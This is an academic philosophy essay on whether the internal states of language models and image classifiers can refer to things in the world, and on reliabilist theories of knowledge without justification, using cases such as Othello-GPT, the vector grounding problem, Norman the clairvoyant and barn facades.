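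*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes that ChatGPT's words can refer because of its designers' intentions. It denies that ChatGPT joins any chain of communication, but holds that its answers can be true or false because people designed it to give true answers to questions. A thermostat that displays 70.3°F has no intentions, yet what it displays can be true. A bank's computer may send offers addressed to "Samuel" to an e-mail account shared by a father and son of that name. Each offer refers to one of them, though no employee was thinking of either. A copy of ChatGPT that came together by accident would produce the same text, but on this view it wouldn't be saying anything true.

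Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences. They think it would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning. An externalist needn't find this very odd, since identical gauges in different cars also differ in what they are about.

The bigger difficulty is that the designers' intention is so general. The thermostat has a sensor in the room, and the bank has a record that links each message to one customer. For an ordinary name such as "Peano", a model has something similar in its training text. For a new name such as "Marion Starlight", it has only the purpose of giving true answers, which doesn't determine whom the name refers to. That purpose also can't provide a bearer for a name that has none. If a model invents a historian and credits him with a book, the name refers to nobody, even though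 the sentence looks just like one about a real historian and the model may go on to give his birthplace and list his other books.

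## Do the states inside a trained network refer to the world?

A language model's internal vectors for "bat" differ depending on whether the surrounding text is about animals or cricket. Accounts of how words refer don't settle whether any of these vectors are about bats, though it seems natural to say that some are. The name "Peano" refers to Peano because people used it for him and passed it on. Nobody has ever used a pattern of activations as a name, so if such a pattern is about bats, something other than a chain of communication has to make it so.

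The same problem arises for brains. Cells in V1, a visual area of the brain, respond to edges in the visual scene, and nobody assigned them that role. Philosophers have tried to explain such cases by finding ordinary relations between an internal state and the world that give the state its content. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that these relations can't involve anything that already has meaning, or the explanation would be circular. The main candidates are the information a state carries about its causes, the function that evolution or learning gave it, and a match in structure between a system's states and something outside the system.

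### A state that fires for cats and foxes

Suppose that one state inside an image classifier is either on or off. It comes on, or fires, for 95% of cats and 40% of foxes. How much a firing reveals depends on how common foxes are. In a town where 1 animal in 100 is a fox and the rest are cats, the probability that a firing comes from a cat is

(0.99 × 0.95) / (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.40) = 0.9405 / 0.9445 ≈ 99.6%.

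In a wood where half the animals are foxes, it is

(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.475 / 0.675 ≈ 70%.

The network is the same in the town and the wood, but foxes cause about 1 in 236 firings in the town and about 3 in 10 in the wood. A theory of content has to explain what the state represents, whether that changes between the two places, and whether a firing for a fox is a mistake.

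### Causal information

On the simplest causal account, a state is about whatever it carries information about. Under Dretske's strict definition, a firing carries the information that there is a cat only if the probability of a cat, given the firing, is 1. The state fails this test in the wood and even in the town, where that probability is 99.6%. It would pass in a town with no foxes, or if we counted the absence of foxes among the channel conditions.

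If the animals also include rabbits, and the state never fires for them, then a firing makes it certain that the animal is a cat or a fox, which wasn't certain before. So by Dretske's definition the state does carry information, namely "cat or fox". If that is also its content, the state is right when it fires for a fox.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because "cat or fox" is a disjunction, a claim with "or" in it. The usual example is a state in a frog's brain that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. Millière and Buckner explain that a simple causal theory gives this state the content "fly or bee". We can do the same for any state, adding each new thing that sets it off to the list, so the state never makes a mistake. But a state that can't be wrong, like a puddle, isn't a representation.

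Loosening the standard doesn't help much. If a state is about whatever usually causes it, then moving the classifier to a place where 90% of the animals are foxes would turn a cat state into a fox state, because foxes cause about 79% of the firings there. If a state is instead about whatever activates it most readily, it would be about cats in all these places. But researchers can generate abstract patterns that activate a unit in an image classifier more strongly than any photograph does, and it would be odd to conclude that the unit was always about those patterns.

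Dretske's own solution, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), was to distinguish a learning period from what comes later. While someone learns a concept, a teacher makes sure that the internal state responds only to the right things, which fixes its content. If the state later responds to something else, it is wrong. Jerry Fodor objected that a fox would also have set off the state during the learning period if one had turned up, so the learner was already disposed to respond to foxes and it was luck that none appeared.

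The answer to Fodor is better for a trained network than for a child. The network's learning period has a definite end, when engineers stop adjusting the weights. And if the state had fired for a fox during training, the algorithm would have changed the weights to make that less likely. But this answer relies on what training rewarded and penalised, not on information alone.

### Selected function

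Teleosemantics is the theory that a state represents what it was selected or trained to carry information about. Ruth Millikan, one of its founders, begins from the idea of a biological function. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts survive and multiply. An internal state that fires for the wrong thing fails at its function, as a heart does when it stops pumping.

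In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan describes beavers that slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, which makes other beavers dive. Many slaps are false alarms, but they still mean danger, because diving helped beavers only when there was danger. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about prey animals, which often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator. They conclude that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether its states have content.

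For a network, training replaces natural selection. The network has to meet these requirements:

- During training, the state carried some information about cats.
- Later layers used the state in producing the network's output.
- Training strengthened or kept the state because this use made the output better.

Suppose the training photographs included both cats and foxes, with correct labels. The state lowered the loss when it fired for a cat, because it helped the network answer "cat", and raised the loss when it fired for a fox. The algorithm therefore strengthened the connections that made the state respond to cats and weakened those that made it respond to foxes, but training stopped before the response to foxes had disappeared. On this account, the state means "cat", and each firing for a fox is an error. When someone takes the classifier from the town to the wood, its reliability falls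 from 99.6% to 70%, but the state's content stays the same because its training history hasn't changed.

This is an advantage over the causal account, but teleosemantics doesn't fully solve the disjunction problem. Evolution favoured frogs that snapped at flies, but in the ponds where frogs evolved, it equally favoured frogs that snapped at small dark moving things, since nearly all of those were flies. Suppose likewise that the training set had contained no foxes, so training never penalised a response to them. Millikan can say that foxes played no part in the state's past successes and so can't be part of its content. This reply excludes foxes, but it doesn't exclude "furry animal with pointed ears", because every cat in the training set was one.

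The labels raise another difficulty, because the loss depends on whether the output matches the label, not on what animal is in the photograph. If the people who labelled the photographs had always called one kind of wildcat a cat, training would have favoured a state that responds to whatever those people call a cat. Teleosemantics can treat accurate labels as merely a means of training the network to respond to cats, but if the labels are systematically wrong, it is unclear whether the state represents cats or whatever the labellers call cats.

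In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of network states may not match human concepts at all, because networks learn under pressures so unlike ours. That seems plausible for the cat state. It may represent something English has no word for, but which is close enough to cats for the classifier to do well.

### Structural correspondence

On the structural account, what a system's states represent depends partly on how they relate to each other. A map of a railway represents the line partly because the order of the dots matches the order of the stations. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) defines a structural correspondence as a way of pairing internal states with external things so that relations among the states preserve a pattern of relations among the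 things. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. For example, distances between activation vectors can match similarities between colours.

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to BERT and two other language models trained on text, and compared the resulting activations with a standard chart that arranges colours by how similar they look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

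A structural match isn't enough for representation, because matches are too easy to find. You can pair any five pebbles of different weights with any five cities of different populations, from the lightest and smallest to the heaviest and largest. The order of the weights then matches the order of the populations, but the pebbles don't represent the cities. Most defenders of the structural account therefore require that the system exploit the match. It must have a task, and its success must depend on how well its internal structure matches the structure outside.

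The best-known example is place cells in rats, neurons in the hippocampus that each respond when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected to each other. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain can find a short path to a goal by running activity through this network while the rat stands still. If those models are right, the rat reaches its goal because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

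Error is then a mismatch that makes the task fail. If a railway map shows two stations in the wrong order, a passenger who relies on it will get off at the wrong stop. If a picture of a fox produces activations in the region where pictures of cats usually fall, and later layers use that region to choose a label, the network has put the fox in the wrong place.

A single state that is on or off has hardly any structure to match. "On" and "off" could correspond to cat and no cat, or to day and night. On the structural account, deciding between "cat" and "cat or fox" requires examining the rest of the network. If there is a separate region for foxes, and later layers respond to the two regions differently, that favours "cat". But structure alone doesn't determine which region represents which animal. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that structural accounts rely on causes and history for this, so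 the three accounts are less like rivals than they first appear.

### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

On the simplest causal account, a state has content if it carries information. The teleosemantic and structural accounts also require the system to use the information or the structural match, which affects how we interpret experiments on networks. A car sits slightly lower when its tank is full, so an engineer could estimate the fuel level by measuring the height of the rear bumper. But no part of the car uses that height to keep track of fuel, so on the accounts that require use, the bumper doesn't represent the fuel level.

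To find out whether a language model represents the grammatical number of a subject, researchers collect sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the model's activations, and train a probe, which is a classifier, to tell the two groups apart from those activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

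To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to alter that information. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Millière and Buckner describe a further test based on the model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe classifies its activations as plural. If changing only the number information in the activations to singular makes the model write the right verb, that is some evidence that the mistake came from a wrong representation.

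Even this doesn't establish that the state is a representation. Millière and Buckner point out that the experiments show that a state carries information and affects behaviour, but that we also need a theory of what the state is supposed to do before we can call it correct or incorrect.

### Places, dates and board games

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave language models, including Llama 2 models, the names of places and events and trained linear probes on the activations. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't do much calculation. The probes recovered approximate locations and dates. As Williams describes it, an event's activity along certain dimensions fell between that of earlier events and that of later ones. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues had already used older models to recover the rough coordinates of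 cities and whether two countries share a border. Larger models did better.

These results are good evidence that text contains geographical information and that models retain it. Decoding this information doesn't show what the models do with it. A model could encode the latitude of Lyon in its activations and never use it to answer a question about Lyon.

The best early evidence that a network uses the information probes find in it came from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict moves from written records of games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still recover which discs were on which squares from the network's activations. When the researchers changed the activations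 so that a probe's output would show a disc as flipped, the network predicted moves that would have been legal on the altered board.

Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This is a small example of a network dividing up its subject differently from the people studying it.

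Later results were less tidy. In 2024, researchers analyzing Othello-GPT found that it keeps track of the board with a large collection of local rules, some of them in conflict, rather than a single compact procedure. Together, the rules give the right answer nearly all the time. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions from taxi rides in New York. It almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map they reconstructed from its output contained streets that don't exist, and the network did much worse when it had to take detours.

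These findings are evidence against the idea that such networks contain an accurate model of their subject, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that particular states represent particular squares. A state that depends on a messy set of rules can still have the function of tracking one square, and it will misrepresent that square when the rules conflict. We should expect cases like this on any account of representation that allows for error.

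Othello-GPT is weaker evidence that a network's states can refer to the physical world. Most of its training games came from a program that picked legal moves at random, so those games were never played with a physical board or discs. The network's states seem to represent positions in an abstract game, which goes beyond the surface pattern of moves but differs from representing a physical place such as Lyon.

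### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, not to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version the vector grounding problem. A language model turns text into vectors and vectors into more text, so it isn't obvious how the vectors could be about anything except text.

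Bender and Koller (2020) make a similar argument with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Even if its replies make sense to her, the argument concludes that its signal "coconut" doesn't refer to coconuts, because it has never had any contact with them.

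Coelho Mollo and Millière answer partly by distinguishing several kinds of grounding. A concept can be linked to sights and movements, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on, or to entries in a database. Each of these links connects one representation to another, which leaves open how any of them connects to the world. They call the connection to the world referential grounding and say it is the only kind that matters for the grounding problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

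Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having rich sensory data isn't the same as being in contact with the world. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers train a network on millions of recorded lives to predict the next few seconds of a recording. Its states for "coconut" would be closely linked to how coconuts look and feel. But like a language model, the network would only have received data that other beings produced by interacting with things. A sceptic could reply that a coconut's shape affects a recording directly but affects a text only through somebody's choice of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

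The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A system's states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. It argues that language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies.

**Information through text.** Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as another link in the chain that passes such information along. Williams doubts that text provides the right kind of correlation, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, invented or merely possible, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

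It may be better to look for information about general facts. If coconuts grew underground, people would have written different sentences about them, and training would have produced different weights. In that sense, a model's states can track where coconuts grow even though no coconut was present during training. The tracking stops when training ends, so if a country later moves its capital, the weights stay the same. This is a limited version of Putnam's complaint about the machine whose talk of apples wouldn't change if all the apples disappeared.

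Selection for accuracy is a harder condition to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on posttraining, where human rankings reward truthfulness among other things. They argue that the model's states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, because whether an answer is truthful depends on how the world is. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in closed domains such as board games.

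One weakness of this argument is that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. A convincing falsehood gets the same reward as a truth, so the function might be to produce answers that satisfy raters. The cat labels have the same problem, but it is probably worse here because recognising a cat is easier than checking a claim about medieval trade. The newer robot models that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in their blog post are a clearer case. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a result in the physical world.

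Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that posttraining controls a model's output without changing its internal representations much, and that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. If the states hardly changed, posttraining can't have given them their content. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, considers the extreme case of a pretrained model that already scores perfectly, so that posttraining changes nothing. If posttraining gave states their content, a copy that went through it would refer to the world and the other wouldn't, although their weights are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd, since people copy models all the time.

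A teleosemanticist can answer both objections by pointing out that selection can preserve a trait as well as create one. Evolution has kept some animal features the same for hundreds of millions of years by eliminating the alternatives. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states that help a model give true answers persist through the further training because they help. This is selection, rather than mere survival, only if training would have changed the states had they led to false answers. That may well be true of many states, but nobody can assume it of all of them.

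Anyone who accepts Twin Earth already thinks that internal duplicates, such as Søgaard's two copies, can differ in what their states are about. It is still uncomfortable that an engineer could give a model's states content by running a process that doesn't change the file. People who find this too hard to accept have a reason to prefer the structural account, which can rely on what a model does now.

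### Are the states only about text?

The structural account also has a problem with models trained on text. Writers often mention neighbouring towns in the same article, so a model that tracks which names occur together will have vectors whose distances resemble those on a map. Williams points out that the model's states may then correspond to geography only because the text does. If the correspondence with the text directly explains the model's success, there is no need to say that the model represents the land.

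Which explanation is better depends on the task. Success at predicting the next word in a collection of articles seems to depend only on patterns in the articles, while success at giving correct distances between towns depends on where the towns are. Researchers could look for cases where the patterns in the text don't match the geography, such as two towns that lie close together on either side of a closed border but are rarely mentioned in the same article. If a model gave the right distance, and its answer changed in the expected way when researchers altered the activations that encode location, then how often articles mention the towns together would be a poor explanation of its answer.

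A critic could always argue that a state inside a language model represents some more complicated property of the text rather than something in the world. Someone could similarly argue that human visual states are only about patterns of light on the retina, since everything people see reaches them through those patterns. Most philosophers reject this because vision helps people deal with objects, not with patterns of light. The critic can answer that a language model deals only with text. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether producing true sentences counts as success in the world or only as success with words. Williams considers it a serious empirical possibility that models trained only on text represent things outside it.

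### Referential profiles

The accounts so far treat the basic case of reference as a link between one state and one thing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, calls this referential atomism and considers it too simple. People judge that a speaker is referring to Paris from a whole pattern of behaviour, such as distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas, drawing sensible conclusions, accepting corrections and being able to return to the subject later. Rhee proposes that reference works through a profile, which includes the descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that let speakers converge on the same thing.

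Language models have no memories or feelings of this kind. But human dealings with the world shape language, language shapes the training data, and training turns relations among words into relations among numbers. A profile of Paris would then be spread across many weights and activations and overlap with other profiles, and the context would determine which parts become active. Rhee says a model's reference, if it has any, is derived from human practice. Experiments that find internal features for particular entities are only indirect evidence for this.

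The proposal is useful because it describes what a network would need inside it to use a borrowed name well, which a causal chain leaves out. It is less useful for deciding what a state is about. Luke's thin profile of Peano fits Gödel, so if profiles determined reference, Luke would be talking about Gödel. Rhee avoids this by keeping the causal chain and adding the profile to it. The profile explains how a system handles a name, while the chain still mostly determines what the name refers to.

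### Content without justification

None of the three accounts of content requires a system to justify anything. The causal account requires a unit's firing to correlate with cats, the teleosemantic account requires a training history in which responding to cats lowered the loss, and the structural account requires a structural match with the world that explains the system's success. An image classifier could satisfy all three while producing only labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they don't claim models know what they mean or have any idea of truth and falsity.

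The accounts don't require a system to recognise its errors either. When the state in the example fires, later layers receive the same signal from it whether the animal is a cat or a fox. Teleosemantics counts firing for the fox as an error because of what happened in training, and the classifier needs no access to that history.

Philosophers who explain content through the giving of reasons, as Brandom does, will say that a network's internal state has no content in the full sense if it lacks justification. They can set a higher standard for beliefs and assertions. But philosophers developed some theories of representation partly to explain how a frog can mistake something else for a fly, and a frog can't give reasons. If content required justification, the frog would have no representations, so it could not make this mistake.

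The wood also shows how little a system can learn about its own reliability from its content. The cat state fires for about 94% of the animals in the town and about 68% of those in the wood. A classifier that counted firings could detect the drop, but rabbits moving into the town would cause the same drop. A person who knows that half the animals in the wood are foxes can calculate that only 70% of the firings there come from cats. The classifier has the same cat state as in the town and cannot make this calculation.

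## Can a reliable belief be knowledge if the believer cannot justify it?

An image classifier's cat state can be about cats even if the classifier can't justify any of its labels. But a belief must be more than about the right thing, or even true, to count as knowledge. Someone who picks the road to Athens by flipping a coin chooses correctly but doesn't know the way. Philosophers long assumed that justification, meaning reasons the believer can give, turns a true belief into knowledge.

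In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief isn't always enough for knowledge. In a well-known case, John sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from him. John's belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck. Reliabilists later asked whether knowledge requires such reasons at all.

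### Goldman's process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. He observes that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, often produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce mostly true beliefs. His proposal also fits how we grade beliefs. If Jones thinks he saw a mountain goat, his belief is better justified when he had a good look from 30 yards than when he caught a glimpse from far away. Goldman sets no exact threshold for reliability, but he doesn't require perfection, so a justified belief can be false.

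Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even perfect reasoning leads to falsehoods if it starts from them. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if its results are mostly true when its inputs are true. His theory then has two rules:

- If a process doesn't start from other beliefs, as in perception, the belief it produces is justified if the process is reliable.
- If a process does start from other beliefs, the new belief is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from are justified.

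Goldman's rules let the risk of error grow with each step, as in Dretske's chain of signals. If each of seven steps preserves truth 90% of the time, the conclusion may be true less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), but it still counts as justified under the rules. Goldman replies that he is describing our ordinary notion of justification, which developed without anyone noticing this problem.

Philosophers often assumed that a person with a justified belief knows that it is justified, knows what justifies it and can say what that is. Goldman rejects all three parts of this internalist requirement. Someone may have learned years ago, from excellent evidence, that Lincoln was born in 1809, and have since forgotten the evidence. She could not justify the belief if asked, but Goldman thinks it is still justified. He also thinks that animals and young children have justified beliefs, although they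 have no views about where their beliefs came from.

Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on what the believer has to go on. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) argues that it depends on the quality of her evidence. To count the belief about Lincoln as justified, internalists have to find something in her present state of mind that supports it, perhaps the feeling of remembering.

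In a common objection to reliabilism, a demon deceives people about everything. Their experiences are just like ours and they reason as carefully as we do, but nearly all their beliefs are false. Most people feel that these beliefs are justified, although the processes that produce them are unreliable. Goldman considers the opposite case, in which a kind demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. He isn't sure whether beliefs formed this way are justified. He suggests, as one option, judging a process by how reliable it is in our world, which would also let the deceived people's beliefs count as justified.

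### Norman and Truetemp

Goldman noticed that reliability isn't always enough to justify a belief. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia and that these memories are false. If Jones ignores them and keeps believing his memories, his beliefs come from a reliable process but don't seem justified. Goldman therefore adds that a belief isn't justified if the believer had another reliable process available, such as considering evidence he already had, that would have led him to give the belief up.

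Laurence BonJour's 1980 examples test whether this repair is enough. Samantha believes, for no reason, that she is clairvoyant. Her clairvoyance gives her a true belief that the President is in New York, but she has strong evidence that he is somewhere else. Goldman's extra condition explains what is wrong with her belief. Norman's case is harder to explain. He is also a reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York.

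BonJour concludes that Norman isn't justified and doesn't know. He argues that, from Norman's own point of view, the belief would be true only by accident, so holding it is irresponsible. If BonJour is right, a reliable process isn't enough for knowledge, even when the believer has no evidence against the belief.

Goldman replied in a later book that Norman does have evidence against his belief. If people could see distant events this way, Norman would probably have noticed signs of it by now, so he ought to conclude that he has no such power. This reply changes the example more than it answers it, since BonJour can say that Norman has no such evidence. Other critics question BonJour's standard. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that the argument against externalism relies on a highly questionable idea of rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism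 and Irrationality*, says that argument wrongly assumes we can easily separate a person's perspective from his psychological processes.

In an example from Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), a surgeon secretly implants a device called a tempucomp in the head of a man named Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and causes him to think of the correct figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He accepts that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea why his thought should be right.

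A reliabilist can reject Lehrer's verdict, or accept it and add a condition. Beebe (2004) rejects it in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*. People who acquire a new perceptual ability go through a long process of adaptation, so the designers would have to do far more than implant a device under Truetemp's scalp. Beebe finds that readers who realize this no longer consider his beliefs unjustified. By contrast, *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds that several reliabilist replies to both cases fail. It proposes that a higher-order consideration about the source of the belief defeats the justification that reliability would otherwise give.

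These judgments are also less stable than the arguments require. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature when the example they had read just before was a clear case of knowledge.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from confusing whether someone believes responsibly with whether he is a good source of information. Norman is a careless believer, and BonJour is right to criticise him. But anyone who knew his record would ask him where the President was, and would be sensible to believe the answer. Whether Norman knows depends partly on whether we attribute knowledge to credit the believer or to identify a good source.

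### What chicken-sexers and blindsight patients can do

Philosophers often use chicken-sexers as a real example of people who form reliable beliefs without being able to give reasons for them. In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom says he has been told that they sort newly hatched chicks into males and females with no idea how they do it. In the version he heard, they think they are using their eyes, but research has shown that they rely on smell.

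Chicken-sexing is a real skill, but the rest of the story is doubtful, so the philosophers' chicken-sexer is best treated as an invented character. In a 1987 study, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported that experts sort about 1,000 chicks an hour, with over 98% accuracy, by looking at the chick's vent. In their test, untrained people sorted 18 photographs with 60.5% accuracy. After brief instructions about where to look and what shape to look for, they reached 84%, comparable to experts on the same pictures. The photographs carried no smell, so sight must be enough for much of the task. And if brief instructions can teach the distinction, a sexer could cite it as a reason.

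Blindsight is better documented. It can occur after damage to the visual area V1. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues tested a patient known as D.B. in the 1970s. He said he saw nothing in part of his visual field. But when they made him guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O, and in some tests he was nearly always right. He was surprised by his results and said he had only been guessing.

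D.B. didn't believe his guesses, so neither side can count them as knowledge without reasons. Brandom therefore imagines "super blindsight", in which the patient is highly reliable and also finds himself convinced that there is a red square in front of him. The reliability is more plausible than the conviction, given how well D.B. did in some tests. A reliabilist will say that the imagined patient knows the square is there, while an internalist will say that he doesn't, because he also believes that he is blind and can't see red squares.

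### The potsherd expert

Brandom's own, less strange example is an archaeologist who has spent years handling broken pottery from Central America. She can reliably, though not perfectly, tell Toltec pieces from Aztec ones by looking, but she can't name any feature that distinguishes them. She distrusts these impressions and never publishes anything without microscopic and chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. When the tests confirm her impression that a piece is Toltec, it seems reasonable for her colleagues to say that she already knew it was.

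If that is right, the internalist is wrong to require that the person who knows can give reasons. But Brandom thinks that the example shows less than many reliabilists suppose. His argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the expert believed she was reliable. She could then argue that she is inclined to call this piece Toltec, that such inclinations of hers are usually right, and that the piece is therefore probably Toltec. That is a reason, so an internalist could also say that she knows.
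2. A case of knowledge without reasons therefore needs someone who is reliable but doesn't take herself to be.
3. It is irresponsible for such a person to form the belief. But irresponsible beliefs are still beliefs, and to define "belief" so as to exclude them would beg the question against the reliabilist. So there can be knowledge without reasons.
4. Now suppose that all of a community's beliefs were like this. Nobody could ever consider anyone reliable, because that would supply a reason.
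5. The members might respond dependably to their surroundings, as instruments do. But they couldn't rely on one another's responses, and they would have no idea of reliability or of knowledge.
6. It isn't clear that they would even have beliefs, since Brandom holds that a belief must be able to serve as a reason for other beliefs.
7. Knowledge without reasons is therefore possible in isolated cases, among people who give reasons for most of what they believe. It can't be the whole of anyone's knowledge.

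Brandom argues that the opposite kind of community is possible. Its children would first learn to sort lollipops into piles by colour. They would start to form beliefs such as "That lollipop is purple" only after adults had found their sorting reliable, and they could then defend that belief by saying that they can tell purple things by looking.

The first three steps are persuasive, but the fifth is weaker. A community might have no concept of reliability and still treat good and bad sources differently. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth found in the 1980s that vervet monkeys learned to ignore a companion whose recorded calls had repeatedly been false. Brandom could answer that a monkey who ignores a call isn't drawing a conclusion, but then the argument depends on the sixth step. That step is hard to accept because it seems to imply that a dog doesn't know where its bowl is, since the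 dog doesn't give or ask for reasons. Anyone who accepts Goldman's view of animals will reject the limit, but not the observation that the usual examples are odd.

### Which process, and in which surroundings?

Only a type of process has a success rate, and the process that produces a single belief belongs to many types. A woman who recognises a goat at dusk is using her eyes, using her eyes in poor light, and recognising goats in poor light at 30 yards. These types may have different success rates. Goldman saw this difficulty, now called the generality problem, in his 1979 paper. If a type is so narrow that it has only one instance, it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. A language model that always picks the most probable next token will usually give the same answer to exactly the same prompt. As a process for answering that one prompt, it would then be right every time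 or wrong every time.

Goldman answers that ordinary thought uses broad types of process, though he admits he can't define them precisely. He suggests that a type shouldn't depend on what the belief is about. Otherwise "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would be a process of its own, and a perfectly reliable one if the Pope were infallible. This restriction suits language models poorly, because a model might be excellent on capital cities and poor on court cases, and a single reliability figure for all subjects would mislead about both.

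Juan Comesaña argued in 2006 that internalists have the same problem, because they have to say which evidence a belief is based on. He proposed that reliabilists use the internalists' answer and treat the relevant type of process as believing this claim on the basis of that evidence. This would help with a person who can be said to have evidence, but it is less clear how to apply it to a network in which thousands of activations contribute to each answer.

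The believer's surroundings also matter. In Goldman's 1976 example, a man with good eyesight looks at a barn in daylight and believes that it is a barn. But he is in a county full of barn facades, which look exactly like barns from the road. In Brandom's version, there are 999 facades and the man happens to be looking at the only real barn. Nothing is wrong with his reasons or with the causal link between the barn and his belief. Goldman and Brandom still think he doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have believed the same about any facade. In a 2014 study by Colaço and colleagues, however, many participants who read such cases said that the man did know.

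Brandom extends the example to ask how wide an area counts. Suppose that the county is one of 100 in its state, that every county has 1,000 barn-like objects, and that the objects in the other 99 are all real barns. Suppose also that the country has 50 states of this size, and that every county in the other 49 has one barn and 999 facades. The chance that a barn-like object is a barn is then:

- 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, in the county;
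- 99,001 in 100,000, or about 99%, in the state;
- 103,901 in 5,000,000, or about 2%, in the country.

If we count only the object in front of him, the chance is 100%. All these figures are correct, and Brandom argues that no natural fact makes one of them the right measure of the man's reliability.

One reply is to measure reliability differently for justification and for knowledge. Goldman treats the processes that justify beliefs as events inside the believer, so on his view the man's belief is justified because his vision is good in general. Knowledge also depends on his immediate surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls these global and local reliability, and notes that Goldman combined them in his 1986 account of knowledge. This distinction explains how the man can be justified without knowing, but it doesn't determine how much of his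 surroundings counts as local.

Brandom replies that to call someone reliable is to endorse an inference from "he believes it" to "it is so". A person who knows only that the man is somewhere in the state can reasonably make that inference, but one who knows which county he is in can't. They start from different premises, so they don't contradict each other. On this view, reliability depends partly on the reasons of whoever is judging, which disappoints philosophers who hoped to explain knowledge in purely natural terms.

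The classifier's cat state indicated a cat more reliably in the town than in the wood. Someone about to use the classifier in the wood should go by its success rate there, and doesn't need to decide which rate is its true reliability.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa responds to the dispute by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target because of the archer's skill, or because one gust of wind blew it off course and another blew it back. Sosa calls it animal knowledge when a belief is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires a good understanding of how one came to be right. The potsherd expert has animal knowledge from her first glance, and her colleagues know something about her skill that she doesn't. Sosa considers reflective knowledge more admirable.

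Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection deserves this status. *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning* (Nagel 2024) quotes passages in which he argues that thinking about our beliefs usually just confirms them, making us more confident but not more accurate. When we ask ourselves why we believe something, we often invent reasons that played no part, and they seem so vivid that we think we are observing them. He says a second-order belief is just another belief, with causes like any other.

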